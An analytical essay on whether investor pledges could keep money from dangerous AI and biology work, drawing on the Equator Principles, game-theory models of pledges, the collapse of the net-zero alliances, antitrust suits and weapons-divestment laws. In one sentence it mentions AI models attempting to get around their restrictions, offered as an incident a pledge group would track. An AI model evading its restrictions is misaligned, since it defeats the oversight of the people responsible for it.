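| Principles for Responsible Investment | To consider ESG issues and report | PRI staff check the minimum requirements | Removal after two years | Five removals in 2020 | More money from clients but no better ESG scores, among active American funds |
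| UK Stewardship Code | To report on how they manage money and influence companies | A regulator reads the reports | Refusal of a place on the list | 64 of 189 applicants refused in 2021 | Unclear |

### Checking for a disaster that hasn't happened

A pledge on AI or dangerous biology could copy the Equator Principles' written steps, such as an outside assessment and a safety plan in the investment contract. A reviewer could easily spot a missing step, as with the Bio Funders Compact. The automatic timetable for removing members is also useful because nobody has to vote against a business partner, but it should cover skipped assessments as well as late reports. Someone outside the group should also be able to refuse an applicant, as the British regulator can.

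Such a pledge might spread among investors in the same way. Venture funds often invest together, so a lead investor that has signed the pledge could ask the others to share the cost of the safety assessment. But the largest banks resisted public campaigns, and the largest AI investors may do the same.

The Equator Principles also rely on the bank's interest in being repaid. A polluted river can lead to a blocked mine and an unpaid loan, so a covenant that prevents the pollution protects the bank, which can then charge less for the loan. A safety test gives much less protection to a bank that lends to an AI developer for five years. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is one in 10,000, the bank will almost certainly be repaid with or without the test, so it has little reason to charge less to a developer that runs one.

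The complaints procedure would fail almost completely for catastrophic risks. People living beside a mine can see dust on their crops and object while there is still time to stop the harm, but the people endangered by a pandemic live all over the world and would see no harm to complain about until the virus had escaped.

A good safety record would also be weak evidence that a pledge works. Suppose the members of a pledge fund 200 laboratories, each with a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. Together, the laboratories would cause about one catastrophe every 50 years. The chance of getting through ten years without one would be about 82% if the members' reviews did nothing, and only slightly higher, about 90%, if the reviews halved the risk.

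The group would have to count smaller and more frequent failures. At a virus laboratory, these could include torn gloves, faulty air filters and infections among staff. At an AI developer, they could include attempts by a model to get around its restrictions, or a release before testing had finished. Companies would have to report these events honestly, which they are less likely to do if every report puts their funding at risk.

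A bank that has adopted the Equator Principles can give a client a few months to repair a leaking waste pond, but a grace period is no use once a developer has published a dangerous model. Naming projects is also riskier in such fields, because a public description of a dangerous experiment might help someone repeat it. Outside reviewers could instead see the details in confidence and publish only whether the funder had followed its rules.

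The group could also test the reviewers. An outside body could send each funder a set of invented proposals, 20 of them with a hidden danger, and count how many of those 20 it approved. A funder that approved eight would have a weak review process, even if its paperwork was complete. The invented proposals would have to avoid teaching anyone a dangerous method. The test would also miss failures caused by the prospect of profit. A venture fund gives up no profit when it rejects an invented start-up, but it may be less careful with a real one that could make its partners rich.

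## Why groups of investors abandon pledges, and what could hold them

Investors acting together may stop a dangerous project that one alone could not, by refusing to fund it. But each would do better by continuing to invest while the others refused, and in the United States a joint refusal may also be illegal. The net-zero alliances, which were among the largest joint pledges in finance, had both problems. The banks' alliance closed in 2025, four years after it began, and the asset managers' group continues with much looser promises.

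### Ten investors and one dangerous project

A hypothetical company asks ten investors to finance a dangerous project. It gives its ordinary business, such as selling its bonds for a fee, only to investors who agree. Each investor that abstains loses $4 million of this business. If at least eight abstain, the company can't raise enough money and the project fails. If the project goes ahead, the damage costs every investor $6 million, including those that abstained.

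| How many of the other nine abstain | Cost to an investor that abstains | Cost to an investor that funds | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | 4 + 6 = 10 | 6 | Fund |
| 7 | 4 | 6 | Abstain |
| 8 or 9 | 4 | 0 | Fund |

An investor is pivotal, meaning that its choice decides the outcome, only when exactly seven others abstain. Once eight have abstained, a ninth or tenth investor that also abstained would pay 4 and prevent nothing. Those two would rather free-ride, enjoying the benefit while others bear the cost.

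All ten investors are better off if eight abstain than if nobody does, but each wants to be one of the two that don't. Abstaining costs an investor 4 whatever the others do and saves it 6 only if exactly seven others abstain, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of that is above two-thirds. If each of the other nine decided independently and had an 80% chance of abstaining, the chance would be only about 30%. An investor that has to guess what the others will do is therefore better off funding the project.

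A threshold pledge that takes effect at eight signatures removes much of the guesswork about whether enough others will refuse, because a signatory no longer risks losing 10 on a refusal that fails. If only five others sign, it owes nothing and is no worse off than if it hadn't signed. If seven others sign, its signature stops the project and saves it 2.

Two investors can still free-ride, and all ten may wait for somebody else to sign first. Requiring all ten to sign would solve this, but then a single investor that doubted the danger could block the pledge.

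The pledge can also fail after it takes effect. With exactly eight signatories, each has a reason to stay, because its departure would revive the project. But a signatory that thinks another will leave can expect to lose 10 if it keeps refusing and 6 if it leaves too, so a rumour of a departure could end the pledge. A clause that releases everyone when membership falls below eight would spare the members who would have stayed the extra loss of 4, though it wouldn't stop the project.

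An outside funder is harder to deal with. Suppose a foreign state fund will supply whatever money the ten refuse. The eight signatories then each lose 4 in business and still suffer the damage of 6. An investor whose signature would complete the eight should sign only if it thinks the chance that an outside funder will step in is below one in three. At one in three, it loses 4 in business plus an expected 2 in damage by signing, the same 6 it would lose by staying out.

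The invented numbers are also favorable to the pledge. If the catastrophe is very unlikely, as in the universal owner's calculation, even a pivotal investor may lose more by signing than it saves.

### A model in which commitments hold

Voluntary promises can work in theory if competitors make them to each other and punish those who cheat. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) shows this for AI developers, who, like investors, are tempted to let others be careful.

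In their model, two developers race for a prize over about 100 rounds. A careful developer pays 1 per round for safety, while a reckless one pays nothing and works 1.5 times as fast. Each round, they share an income of 4 in proportion to their speed. The first to finish wins 10,000, or they split it if they tie. A reckless developer may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained.

If the chance of disaster is 60%, the model's formulas give these average gains per round:

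| | The other is careful | The other is reckless |
|---|---|---|
| A careful developer gains | 51 | 0.6 |
| A reckless developer gains | 61 | 31 |

A developer gains more by being reckless, whatever the other developer does. But if both are reckless, each gains 31, compared with 51 if both are careful.

Han and colleagues then let the developers make a deal to be careful before the race starts. Committing has a small cost, and the deal exists only if both agree. A developer can follow one of five strategies:

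- Commit, keep the promise, and punish a partner that breaks it.
- Commit and keep the promise, but leave the punishing to others.
- Commit and then cheat.
- Refuse to commit and take risks openly.
- Refuse to commit but be careful anyway.

Developers that follow either of the first two strategies are reckless when the other side won't commit.

The punishment slows the cheat in later rounds, but it also slows the developer that imposes it. In the more effective version, the cheat's speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, so the cheat falls behind. In the less effective version, the punisher's speed falls to zero and the cheat can still win. Han and colleagues also try a version in which an outside institution punishes the cheat without slowing the other developer.

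They calculate which strategies last in a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whoever is doing well. Developers that openly take risks do best when disaster is unlikely. When the risk is moderate, those that commit and punish do best. When it is high, most developers are careful without any deal. At moderate risk, the chance to make a deal leads to less recklessness than punishment alone, especially when punishment is not very effective. The outside institution produces similar results.

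The deal works because a developer gains little by refusing it. A developer that refuses can't get a payoff of 61 by exploiting a careful rival, because the rival will be reckless too and both will get 31. A threshold pledge protects its signatories in much the same way, since none of them has to be careful alone.

But the model assumes that every breach of a deal is discovered, and that it is punished if anyone is willing to impose the punishment. Breaches involving private investments would often stay hidden. If outsiders discover only a quarter of breaches, a fund that can gain $4 million by cheating will be deterred only by a penalty of more than $16 million.

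The model also leaves out everyone except the developers. A disaster wipes out the reckless developer's own gains and harms nobody else, so with the numbers above, recklessness counts as the best outcome for the group whenever the chance of disaster is below about one in three. Han and colleagues see an advantage in letting developers opt out and take such risks openly. That is reasonable when the risk is a failed product, but not when it is a pandemic that would harm people outside the race.

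Finally, developers in the model can't leave a deal halfway through the race or vote to weaken it, whereas members of the net-zero alliances could do both.

### How the net-zero alliances came apart

The banks' alliance began in 2021 and had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). Members set climate targets and promised to report on them openly. An insurers' climate group closed in 2024, as Jessop of Reuters noted, but the banks' alliance still looked solid that autumn.

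Then Donald Trump, who had promised more oil and gas drilling, won the presidential election. ESG Dive (2025) reported that six large American banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs, left between late December 2024 and early January 2025. Canada's six largest banks followed before the end of January, and Japanese banks left too.

In April the remaining members loosened the rules. Banks no longer had to aim to limit warming to 1.5°C and could instead aim for "well below" 2°C, the upper limit in the Paris climate agreement (Argus Media, *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative*, 2025). The alliance was also turning requirements into recommendations, according to internal documents seen by AFP.

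The looser rules may have been meant to keep cautious banks in, but Triodos, a strict Dutch bank, left that month because most members had voted for the change. Its chief economist, Stegeman (2025), argued that voluntary promises fail as soon as they threaten profits, and called for binding law instead.

The British banks HSBC and Barclays left in July and August respectively, and the Swiss bank UBS also withdrew that summer. Barclays said that, with most of the global banks gone, the alliance "no longer has the membership to support our transition". This resembles what happens in the ten-investor game, where a member leaves because the others have left or soon will.

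On 27 August the alliance's steering group paused its work and asked members to vote on replacing the membership with a set of guidelines, according to UNEP FI (2025), the UN finance initiative that had launched the alliance. Members agreed, and the alliance closed on 3 October. Its guidance on climate targets remains online. The latest version, ESG Dive found, refers to banks in general instead of the alliance and its signatories, so no bank is pledging to follow it.

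Banks that left the alliance could keep their own targets. The steering group had urged banks to keep carrying out their net-zero commitments, and Barclays' statement implies that it still planned its own transition. But the alliance no longer gathers members' reports, and nobody seems to have published a full count of the targets that former members kept, weakened or dropped.

The Net Zero Asset Managers initiative suspended its work in January 2025, shortly after BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left. BlackRock cited confusion about its practices and legal inquiries from public officials, according to SDG News. In October the initiative stopped asking members to align their portfolios with net zero by 2050, according to Bloomberg Law's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025).

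The Net Zero Asset Managers initiative reopened in February 2026 with more than 250 signatories, who set their own targets and report on them each year. It republished existing targets unless a signatory had asked to review them, which kept many of the old promises formally in place (Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, 2026). BlackRock did not return, and fewer members were headquartered in the United States than before. T. Rowe Price and Wellington, two American firms, signed only through their European and British businesses, according to Insurance Journal's *T. Rowe Among Signatories to Resurrected Net Zero Alliance* (2026).

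Tara Irwin, an analyst at the British investment platform Hargreaves Lansdown, called the new approach "pragmatic" in Investment Week's *Net Zero Asset Managers Initiative relaunches with 250 signatories*. But she added that membership had become more a general statement of intent than a sign of good climate practice.

### When a joint refusal is an illegal boycott

Competition law protects customers from rivals who agree not to compete. The ten investors in the game are rivals, because each would normally try to win the company's business. If each separately decides that the project is too dangerous, the company has failed to persuade them. But if they agree that none of them will finance it, the company can no longer make them compete for its business, and a court might treat their agreement as a group boycott.

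American officials have applied this reasoning to climate pledges. Hogan Lovells' *FTC and DOJ support Republican state attorneys general* quotes a letter in which state attorneys general complained that the members of one net-zero alliance were "direct competitors" who used their market influence to pursue a collective climate agenda. Some members of Congress made similar accusations against the banks' alliance. No court seems to have decided whether a joint pledge to limit lending is illegal.

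In the leading case, which concerns shareholders, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard, three of the largest asset managers, in November 2024. Two more states joined later. Together, the three managers owned about 25% to 34% of each of seven American coal producers, and smaller shares of two others. The states accuse them of using these shares to make the companies produce less coal, raising its price and the investors' profits.

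Most of the claims survived the first challenge. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Texas considered two federal laws in its *Memorandum Opinion and Order on Motions to Dismiss* (2025). The Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. The Clayton Act forbids buying or using shares in a way that may substantially reduce competition, but it protects investors who hold shares "solely for investment" and don't use them to substantially reduce competition.

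The court counted the climate pledges themselves as evidence. BlackRock and Vanguard allegedly joined one initiative on the same day, followed by State Street a few weeks later. Members committed to pursuing net-zero emissions across their portfolios. The investors then allegedly voted against coal companies' directors or urged the companies to cut output. According to the states, the nine companies' output fell by 18–19% between 2019 and 2022, while prices rose by 21–25%.

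At this stage the court had to assume that the states' allegations were true. According to ESG Today, it acknowledged that the states had no direct evidence of a conspiracy and that the circumstantial evidence was "a close call". Energy prices also rose around the world in 2021 and 2022 for reasons unrelated to these investors, so the states still have to prove that the investors caused the increase. The states also say that privately owned coal companies in one large market produced more as prices rose. If so, the alleged pressure raised the price of coal while other producers replaced some of the output.

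The federal government sided with the states. In their *Statement of Interest of the Federal Trade Commission and the United States* (2025), the Federal Trade Commission and Department of Justice argue that a climate goal is no defence here, just as airlines could not defend fixing prices by showing that it reduced the number of polluting flights. By the same argument, ten investors accused of illegally boycotting a virus laboratory could not defend themselves by proving that its work was dangerous. They would have to show that they had made no agreement, or that their agreement had not unreasonably restrained trade.

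Vanguard settled in February 2026 without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay $29.5 million, a small sum for such a large company, but it also accepted five years of restrictions on its American funds, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*. It must leave the Principles for Responsible Investment, and it may not urge companies to cut their carbon emissions. It also may not take part in any group that requires climate commitments from its members.

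Vanguard also promised not to pressure companies to change their behaviour by selling shares or threatening to. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Vanguard Settles on ESG* (2026) treats this as the most notable term. Together with the ban on urging emissions cuts, this promise stops Vanguard from using either share sales or persuasion to pursue climate goals in those funds.

BlackRock and State Street are still fighting the lawsuit. In early November 2026 they persuaded the judge to narrow it, but claims by Iowa and Nebraska on behalf of electricity consumers survived (Jarvis, 2026, *BlackRock, State Street Get State AG Coal Suit Trimmed*). Texas may become less keen on the case, because its voters elected a Democrat, Nathan Johnson, as their next attorney general that month (Law360, *Democrat Nathan Johnson Wins Race For Texas AG*). The other states can carry on even if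 Texas withdraws.

### Laws against investors who boycott

An investor that refuses funding on its own has made no agreement for a competition court to examine, but some American states will punish it anyway. A 2021 Texas law, SB 13, stops state bodies from investing in or hiring companies that "boycott" fossil fuel producers. *Texas Judge Strikes Down Anti-ESG "Boycott" Law* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) notes that the definition includes any action intended to "limit commercial relations with" such producers, with some exceptions. A bank's pledge to exclude coal could easily fit that definition.

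In the ten-investor game, such a law raises the cost of abstaining. Suppose an investor that abstains loses 3 in state business on top of the original 4. Abstaining now costs it 7 and spares it only 6 in damage, so it won't sign even if its signature is the eighth. No threshold pledge can change that, even though the group as a whole would still gain slightly if eight abstained, because they would pay 56 and spare all ten a total of 60.

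BlackRock's experience shows how much an investor may do to get off such a blacklist. Texas had blacklisted the firm over its ESG practices but removed it in 2025. *How BlackRock Became Texas' Comeback Kid* (Bernd, 2026) describes how the firm's chief executive later joined the state's governor to announce a $30 million gift to train 12,000 Texans in electrical trades. BlackRock had other reasons to make the gift, since it also hopes to profit from the boom in data centres, which need electricians.

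Courts have not settled whether these laws are constitutional. A federal judge struck down SB 13 in February 2026, ruling that it was too vague and penalised protected speech, such as warning about the risks of fossil fuels. On 29 May an appeals court suspended that ruling, according to the Climate Litigation Database's entry on *American Sustainable Business Council v. Hancock*. One of its judges, James Ho, wrote that the law is "about spending, not speech" and that states may boycott those who boycott others.

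Texas then resumed enforcing SB 13, as The Bond Buyer's *Texas again enforcing law targeting fossil fuel boycotters* reported. When the appeals court heard arguments on 5 November, the judges said there "seems to be an arbitrariness" in the law (Brewer, 2026, *5th Circ. Pushes Texas To Explain ESG Energy Boycott Law*). Texas can keep enforcing the law while the appeal continues.

In April 2026, Oklahoma's highest court ruled that the state could not apply a similar law to the pension fund for public employees, according to Ballotpedia's *Oklahoma Supreme Court strikes down fossil fuel divestment law* (2026). But The Bond Buyer's *Oklahoma fossil fuel boycotter law ruled unconstitutional* reported that the state can apparently still refuse government contracts worth $100,000 or more to the firms on its list.

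These laws protect fossil fuels and don't cover AI or virus research, so an investor could exclude a dangerous laboratory without breaking them. But a state that wanted to attract AI companies could pass a similar law to protect them.

### Politics, competition law or profit?

The timing suggests politics as the first explanation. The American banks left the alliance within a few weeks, between Trump's election and his inauguration. No court had ruled against a net-zero alliance, and the Texas and Oklahoma laws were several years old, but control of the federal government was about to change. Political pressure was not entirely new, though, since four of the six banks had left the Equator Principles earlier in 2024.

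The alliances' political opponents could use competition law as a serious threat against members. This threat was probably a strong reason for asset managers to leave their initiative, because Texas and its allies sued three of them in November 2024 and BlackRock left less than two months later. An investor may leave to avoid years of litigation even if it expects to win.

Competition law is a less convincing explanation for the banks, which were not defendants in that lawsuit. It also explains only some of the changes the alliances made. Turning requirements into recommendations makes an agreement look less like a boycott, but replacing 1.5°C with a looser temperature limit doesn't, because competitors can conspire to reach either goal. The looser limit looks more like an attempt to make membership easier.

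Stegeman's explanation, profit, seems the most obvious. As chief economist of Triodos, which attracts customers by being stricter than other banks, Stegeman has some interest in this explanation, though Triodos did leave the alliance when its rules became weaker. But the alliance's members had been lending much like other banks, so the pledge can't have cost them much business by then. They may have been thinking of future costs, because their 2030 targets were only five years away.

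Politics therefore seems to explain most of the American departures, with competition law as a major reason for asset managers and a convenient one for banks. Profit helps to explain why so few members resisted. A bank that had gained many customers from membership would have had a reason to stay and argue with the new government. The later British and Swiss departures were probably due more to the earlier ones, as Barclays' statement suggests. Nobody can measure precisely how much each cause mattered, because a bank may give a legal reason for a political or commercial decision.

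### Ways to hold a group together

The safest option under competition law is for each investor to make its own pledge. The federal agencies say the law leaves plenty of room for ordinary investing and for shareholders who want better corporate governance. The asset managers' initiative has moved toward individual pledges by letting each member set its own targets.

Separate pledges bring back the problem that a threshold pledge was meant to solve. An investor that promises to refuse whatever the others do may pay 10 in the game and stop nothing. If it promises to refuse only when seven others do, it does not have to act alone, but its pledge could be illegal because it invites competitors to make an agreement. The federal agencies argued in the Texas case that accepting an offer to join a common plan can prove that competitors acted together.

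Lawmakers could remove this risk with a safety exemption. For example, a law could let investors jointly refuse to pay for experiments meant to make a pandemic virus more transmissible, if a regulator approved the agreement first and reviewed it every three years. The exemption would have to be narrow. Otherwise, investors in two leading AI developers could declare a third too dangerous to fund, and profit when it ran out of money.

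A government could instead sponsor the pledge, deciding which activities the pledge covers and inviting investors to sign, so that investors would not be choosing which companies to shut out. But an official invitation doesn't automatically protect investors from competition law, and a later government may withdraw its support. A UN body backed the banks' alliance, but that did not protect the alliance from Congress or the states. If a government is confident that nobody should fund an activity, it could also ban the funding, which would bind even investors who would never sign.

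The group can also discourage members from leaving by requiring a deposit. Suppose each of the ten investors signs and deposits 5, which it forfeits if it starts funding the project. Without the deposit, two of them could leave and gain 4 each, because the other eight would still refuse to fund it. With the deposit, each would lose 1 by leaving. If a hostile state raised the cost of abstaining to 7, a deposit of 5 would no longer keep those two from leaving. The group would need deposits of more than 7, and few investors would deposit that much if they expected the politics to change.

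A notice period would require less of members at the start. If members had to keep their promises for a year after announcing their departure, the six banks that left in the weeks before an inauguration would still have been bound, and the remaining members would have had time to find replacements. Members could also require unanimous consent to weaken the rules. Triodos could then have blocked the looser rules that members voted for in April 2025, although the banks that wanted them might have left instead.

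Deposits and notice periods make a pledge more binding, but they also make it look more like an agreement among competitors to refuse business. Without a safety exemption, an American investor's lawyers would probably advise against both.

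## How refusing to finance weapons became law in some countries

Twelve countries have passed laws against investing in cluster munitions. In Ireland, a public pension fund decided to sell its shares in the producers before the law passed. Campaigners have had less success against investment in nuclear weapons. More than 100 financial institutions have restricted investment in nuclear weapons producers, but the value of other investors' holdings has risen, and several European institutions have recently loosened their rules.

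### From one fund's decision to a national ban

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that scatters many small explosives over a wide area. Some don't explode right away and kill people who find them later. Humanity & Inclusion's *2026 Monitor Warns of Growing Threats to Cluster Munition Ban* (2026) cites 1,063 reported deaths and injuries in 2025, 87% of them among civilians. This harm is far smaller than a global catastrophe, but cluster munitions are the clearest example of a voluntary refusal to finance weapons becoming law.

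Before Ireland banned investment in cluster munitions, its National Pensions Reserve Fund announced that it would withdraw its money from six international companies involved in making them. In December 2008 Ireland ratified the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans the weapons, and the Irish law that carried out the treaty also banned investment in them. Stop Explosive Investments, a campaign against financing these weapons, describes it as the first law carrying out the treaty to include such a ban. Belgium had banned the financing of producers in 2007, before the treaty existed. The Irish fund managed public money, so its decision is weak evidence on whether pledges by private investors lead to laws.

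The treaty doesn't mention investment. But its first article forbids member states to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what the treaty prohibits, and lending to a company that makes the weapons looks a lot like assistance. By 2018, 35 states had said that the clause covers investment, according to Stop Explosive Investments (2018), but they differed on which investments. Lebanon says it also covers investment in any company that finances a producer, which could rule out shares in many large banks. Australia's attorney-general said it covers an investment only if the investor intended to help produce the weapons.

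A bank can't easily work out from such a statement which shares it may buy, so a specific law is more useful. As of April 2026, 67 member states had passed laws to carry out the treaty, and 12 of them had banned investment, according to a background paper from the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026). The bans differ a good deal:

| Country | What the law forbids | What it seems to allow |
|---|---|---|
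| Belgium (2007) | Giving a producer credit or guarantees, or buying its securities for one's own account | Buying securities on behalf of clients |
| New Zealand (2009) | Investing money with the intention or knowledge that it will go into developing or producing the weapons | Investing without that intention or knowledge |
| Netherlands (2013) | Lending to a producer, or buying or offering its securities | Funds and indexes with less than 5% in producers; finance for a producer's other projects |
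| Switzerland (2013) | Lending or giving money to make the weapons; buying a producer's shares or bonds to get around that ban | Ordinary shareholdings |

The laws of Samoa and of Saint Kitts and Nevis use almost the same wording as New Zealand's, and Liechtenstein's law resembles Switzerland's. Luxembourg forbids anyone from "knowingly" financing the weapons. Spain bans financing in a single sentence. Italy had already made financial assistance a crime, and passed a more detailed law in 2021.

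If a pension fund in New Zealand buys a producer's shares from another investor, the producer receives none of the money, so a prosecutor would struggle to show that the fund knew its money would pay for production. The Dutch law avoids this problem because it covers the producer's securities, whoever sells them. But if producers make up 4% of an index, a €10 billion fund that tracks the index can lawfully hold €400 million of their shares. A Dutch bank can also lend to a producer if the loan is earmarked for a separate project, though Muñoz and Snyder consider that kind of earmarking close to worthless.

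A Dutch institution that breaks the rule faces a basic fine of €500,000 and a maximum of €1 million. In Saint Kitts and Nevis, an offender can go to prison for up to ten years. No fine or conviction under any of these laws seems to have become public. Investors may be obeying the laws, or regulators may not be checking closely. A €1 million fine is small for a large bank, but headlines about illegally financing cluster bombs would probably do it more harm.

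### How Don't Bank on the Bomb keeps its lists

Campaigners against nuclear weapons have had to do much of the work that a regulator would do under a ban. PAX and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) publish lists of producers and their financiers under the name Don't Bank on the Bomb. Muñoz and Snyder wrote the latest, in April 2026.

A company goes on the main list if it has private investors or lenders and does work specific to nuclear weapons, such as building a warhead or a missile designed to carry one. The campaign now also counts work on submarines that carry nuclear weapons. Doubtful cases go on a watchlist, which includes Moog, which is replacing switches that arm and disarm an American nuclear missile, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, whose subsidiary delivered a supercomputer that weapons laboratories use for simulations. Muñoz and Snyder say investors who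 want a strict exclusion should at least investigate these companies.

Muñoz and Snyder's list of financiers includes every institution they found in a loan or underwriting deal since January 2023, and every investor they found owning at least 0.5% of a producer's shares or bonds. The list leaves out smaller holdings, such as a pension fund's 0.1% stake in a missile maker.

The campaign also scores institutions that say they exclude producers. Don’t Bank on the Bomb's *Runners-Up* sets out four tests:

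1. The policy excludes whole companies, wherever they are based, including those that take part through joint ventures.
2. It covers every kind of nuclear weapons work, from development to maintenance.
3. It applies to all of the institution's products, including index funds and money that outside managers look after.
4. A check finds no investments in the producers.

An institution that passes all four tests enters the Hall of Fame. Those that fail any are runners-up, with a star for each test they pass. A bank that refuses to lend to missile makers but sells an index fund that invests in them fails the third test. The fourth test is the most valuable, because a bank can pass the other three with a well-written document.

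ICAN reports that the number of institutions that at least partly exclude nuclear weapon producers grew from 35 in 2014 to 109 in 2023. Don't Bank on the Bomb's *Hall of Fame* lists 55 that exclude them completely. The other 54 policies have loopholes, according to Altiorem's *Moving away from mass destruction*. The campaign hasn't published a newer count, and some of these institutions have since weakened their policies.

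The number of financiers fell for several years. Common Dreams (2021) reported a drop from 390 to 338, as 127 institutions left the list of financiers and 75 joined it. The number fell to 260 in the 2024 analysis, then rose to 301 in 2026. Part of the rise may come from changes to the list of producers, which gained two companies and lost one.

The amount of money tells a less encouraging story, as Muñoz and Snyder's figures show:

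| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares and bonds held | $461 billion | $477 billion | $514 billion | $709 billion |
| Loans and underwriting | $286 billion | $276 billion | $270 billion | $300 billion |

Holdings rose by 38% in the last year. Higher share prices probably explain much of this, but the producers also had plenty of willing shareholders. Four American managers, Vanguard, BlackRock, Capital Group and State Street, held just over half of the total. A decision by any one of them to exclude the producers would involve more money than the exclusions of many small European funds.

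### A treaty without the countries that matter most

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017, bans making, owning and using nuclear weapons. Like the cluster munitions treaty, it also forbids members to assist anyone in doing so. More than half of the world's countries have signed or joined it, but no country with nuclear weapons has.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons may have encouraged investors to exclude producers. After it came into force in 2021, the number of institutions with exclusions rose from 77 to more than 100, the biggest rise ICAN had recorded. Muñoz reports in *260 profiteers from the nuclear weapons industry* that the number of financiers had also fallen by a quarter since then. However, ICAN campaigned for the treaty and has an interest in crediting it. The number of financiers later rose to 301, reversing about half of the drop.

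Only three of the 301 financiers come from countries that have joined the treaty, and all three are South African. This is weaker evidence that the treaty works than it seems, because the countries with the largest financial industries, such as the United States, Britain and Japan, never joined. Their banks and funds would dominate the list even if the treaty had no effect.

European Union rules show how much official backing matters. In December 2025 the European Commission limited the weapons that count as unacceptable under its sustainable finance rules to anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions, chemical weapons and biological weapons. It stated that nuclear weapons were not included, although many European investors refuse to invest in them. Earlier that year, twelve financial institutions had asked for a wider definition.

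### Has any producer left?

No company seems to have given up nuclear weapons work because investors refused to fund it. Two companies on earlier lists have changed what they do or say, but Muñoz and Snyder don't credit investors with either change.

Jacobs Solutions, an American engineering company, used to help run a nuclear weapons site in Nevada. In September 2024 it spun off that business, which merged with another contractor, Amentum. The merger made Amentum a listed company, so anyone can now buy its shares. An investor that had sold its Jacobs shares because of the Nevada site would have been right to take Jacobs off its exclusion list afterwards, but the work at the site continued under Amentum.

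The Indian conglomerate Larsen & Toubro has said since 2021 that it doesn't make nuclear weapons or their delivery systems. But until at least March 2023, it said on its website that it had designed and produced the launch system for a nuclear-capable missile. Several investors still exclude it because they can't tell what it does now. Secrecy about weapons work makes it hard for a company to prove that it has stopped, which gives it less reason to stop.

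### How Norway's fund excluded companies

Norway's sovereign wealth fund invests the country's oil and gas income. It owns shares in more than 7,000 companies, and in 2004 it adopted ethical guidelines that became a model for other investors. The Council on Ethics' *The Council’s activities, 2015–2025* describes how the system worked until November 2025:

1. The finance ministry set written criteria, with broad support in parliament. Some concerned products, such as nuclear weapons and tobacco. Others concerned conduct, such as serious human rights abuses.
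2. The Council on Ethics, an independent body, searched the fund's holdings for companies that met the criteria. It asked them for information, and a company accused of misconduct could comment on a draft of the findings.
3. The council recommended that the fund exclude the company or place it under observation, usually for four years.
4. Norges Bank, the central bank, which manages the fund, made the decision.
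5. The bank published its decision, and the council published its reasons.
6. Every year the council checked whether the grounds for each exclusion still applied.

Between 2015 and 2025 the bank excluded 88 companies on the council's advice and readmitted 20. In seven cases the council recommended exclusion, but the bank chose to put the company under observation instead.

The fund had to exclude any company that made a forbidden product, but the bank could decide to keep a company that had behaved badly and try to change it. Even the product rules needed interpretation. A nuclear weapon has hundreds of specially made components, and the council thought it impractical to exclude the maker of every one. In 2017 it hired a nuclear weapons expert to help decide which were "key". In 2021 the ministry settled a long-running question by adding delivery systems to the rules, so the fund also had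 to exclude companies that build submarines for nuclear missiles.

Muñoz and Snyder nevertheless found that the fund held $6.1 billion in companies on their list, which suggests Norway's definition was narrower than theirs. But outsiders could see both the rule and the holdings and argue about the difference.

### Why parliament suspended the system

In August 2025 Norway's oil fund sold its shares in Caterpillar, the American machinery maker, because Israel was using the company's bulldozers in the war in Gaza. Jens Stoltenberg, Norway's finance minister and a former head of NATO, feared that the decision would set a "template". The fund might then have had to sell up to $230 billion of technology shares, according to Bloomberg's *Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause* (2025).

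Cecilie Hellestveit, who resigned from the council in protest, said that this fear "had no root in reality" and that the technology shares had not been at risk (Bloomberg, *Norway Big Tech Holdings Weren’t at Risk, Ex-Ethics Adviser Says*, 2025). The council had never published a recommendation to sell them, so it is now impossible to know whether she was right. Politicians had supported the system for two decades but stopped it when they thought it might lead the fund to sell its most profitable shares. Banks that made pledges similarly found it much easier to stop financing coal than oil and gas.

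Parliament voted 85 to 17 for the suspension on 4 November 2025, European Pensions' *Norway’s parliament votes to suspend ethical guidelines for GPFG* reported. Parliament skipped the usual committee stage, according to ICAN Norge's *Hva skjer med Oljefondets investeringer?*. Three days later, the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament’s Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025) announced temporary rules. The old criteria and existing exclusions remain, but the council can no longer recommend new exclusions and the bank can no longer make them. Instead, the council sends the bank a private risk assessment. The bank can then talk to the company, vote its shares or sell them as an ordinary investment decision.

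The council may still publicly recommend that the fund readmit a company. Until parliament agrees on new rules, the council's public recommendations can therefore only shorten the list of exclusions.

### The proposal to readmit nuclear weapons makers

A government committee under Svein Gjedrem, a former head of the central bank, proposed those new rules on 15 October 2026. According to NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026), the council would again assess companies but would not recommend what the bank should do about them. The bank would normally try to influence a company first and exclude it if that failed. It would still publish its exclusions and the reasons for them.

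The ban on nuclear weapons makers would stay but would exempt companies based in countries that are allied with Norway and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises as nuclear powers, namely the United States, Britain and France. Most of the companies on the campaign's list are based in these three countries. The fund could again buy shares in Boeing, Lockheed Martin and BAE Systems, according to Realtid's *Norska oljefonden kan få investera i kärnvapen efter förslag om regeländring*.

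Gjedrem made a moral case for the change, saying "it is ethical to produce nuclear weapons" within the Non-Proliferation Treaty (ICAN's *Norwegian review recommends opening wealth fund to nuclear weapons producers*). Stoltenberg called it a "paradox" that Norway depends on NATO's nuclear weapons while its fund can't invest in their makers. But a Green politician called the proposal "completely crazy", and the leader of the youth wing of Stoltenberg's own party objected to earning money "at the risk of wiping out humanity" (Norway's News in English, *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm*, 2026). Only the right-wing Progress Party welcomed it warmly.

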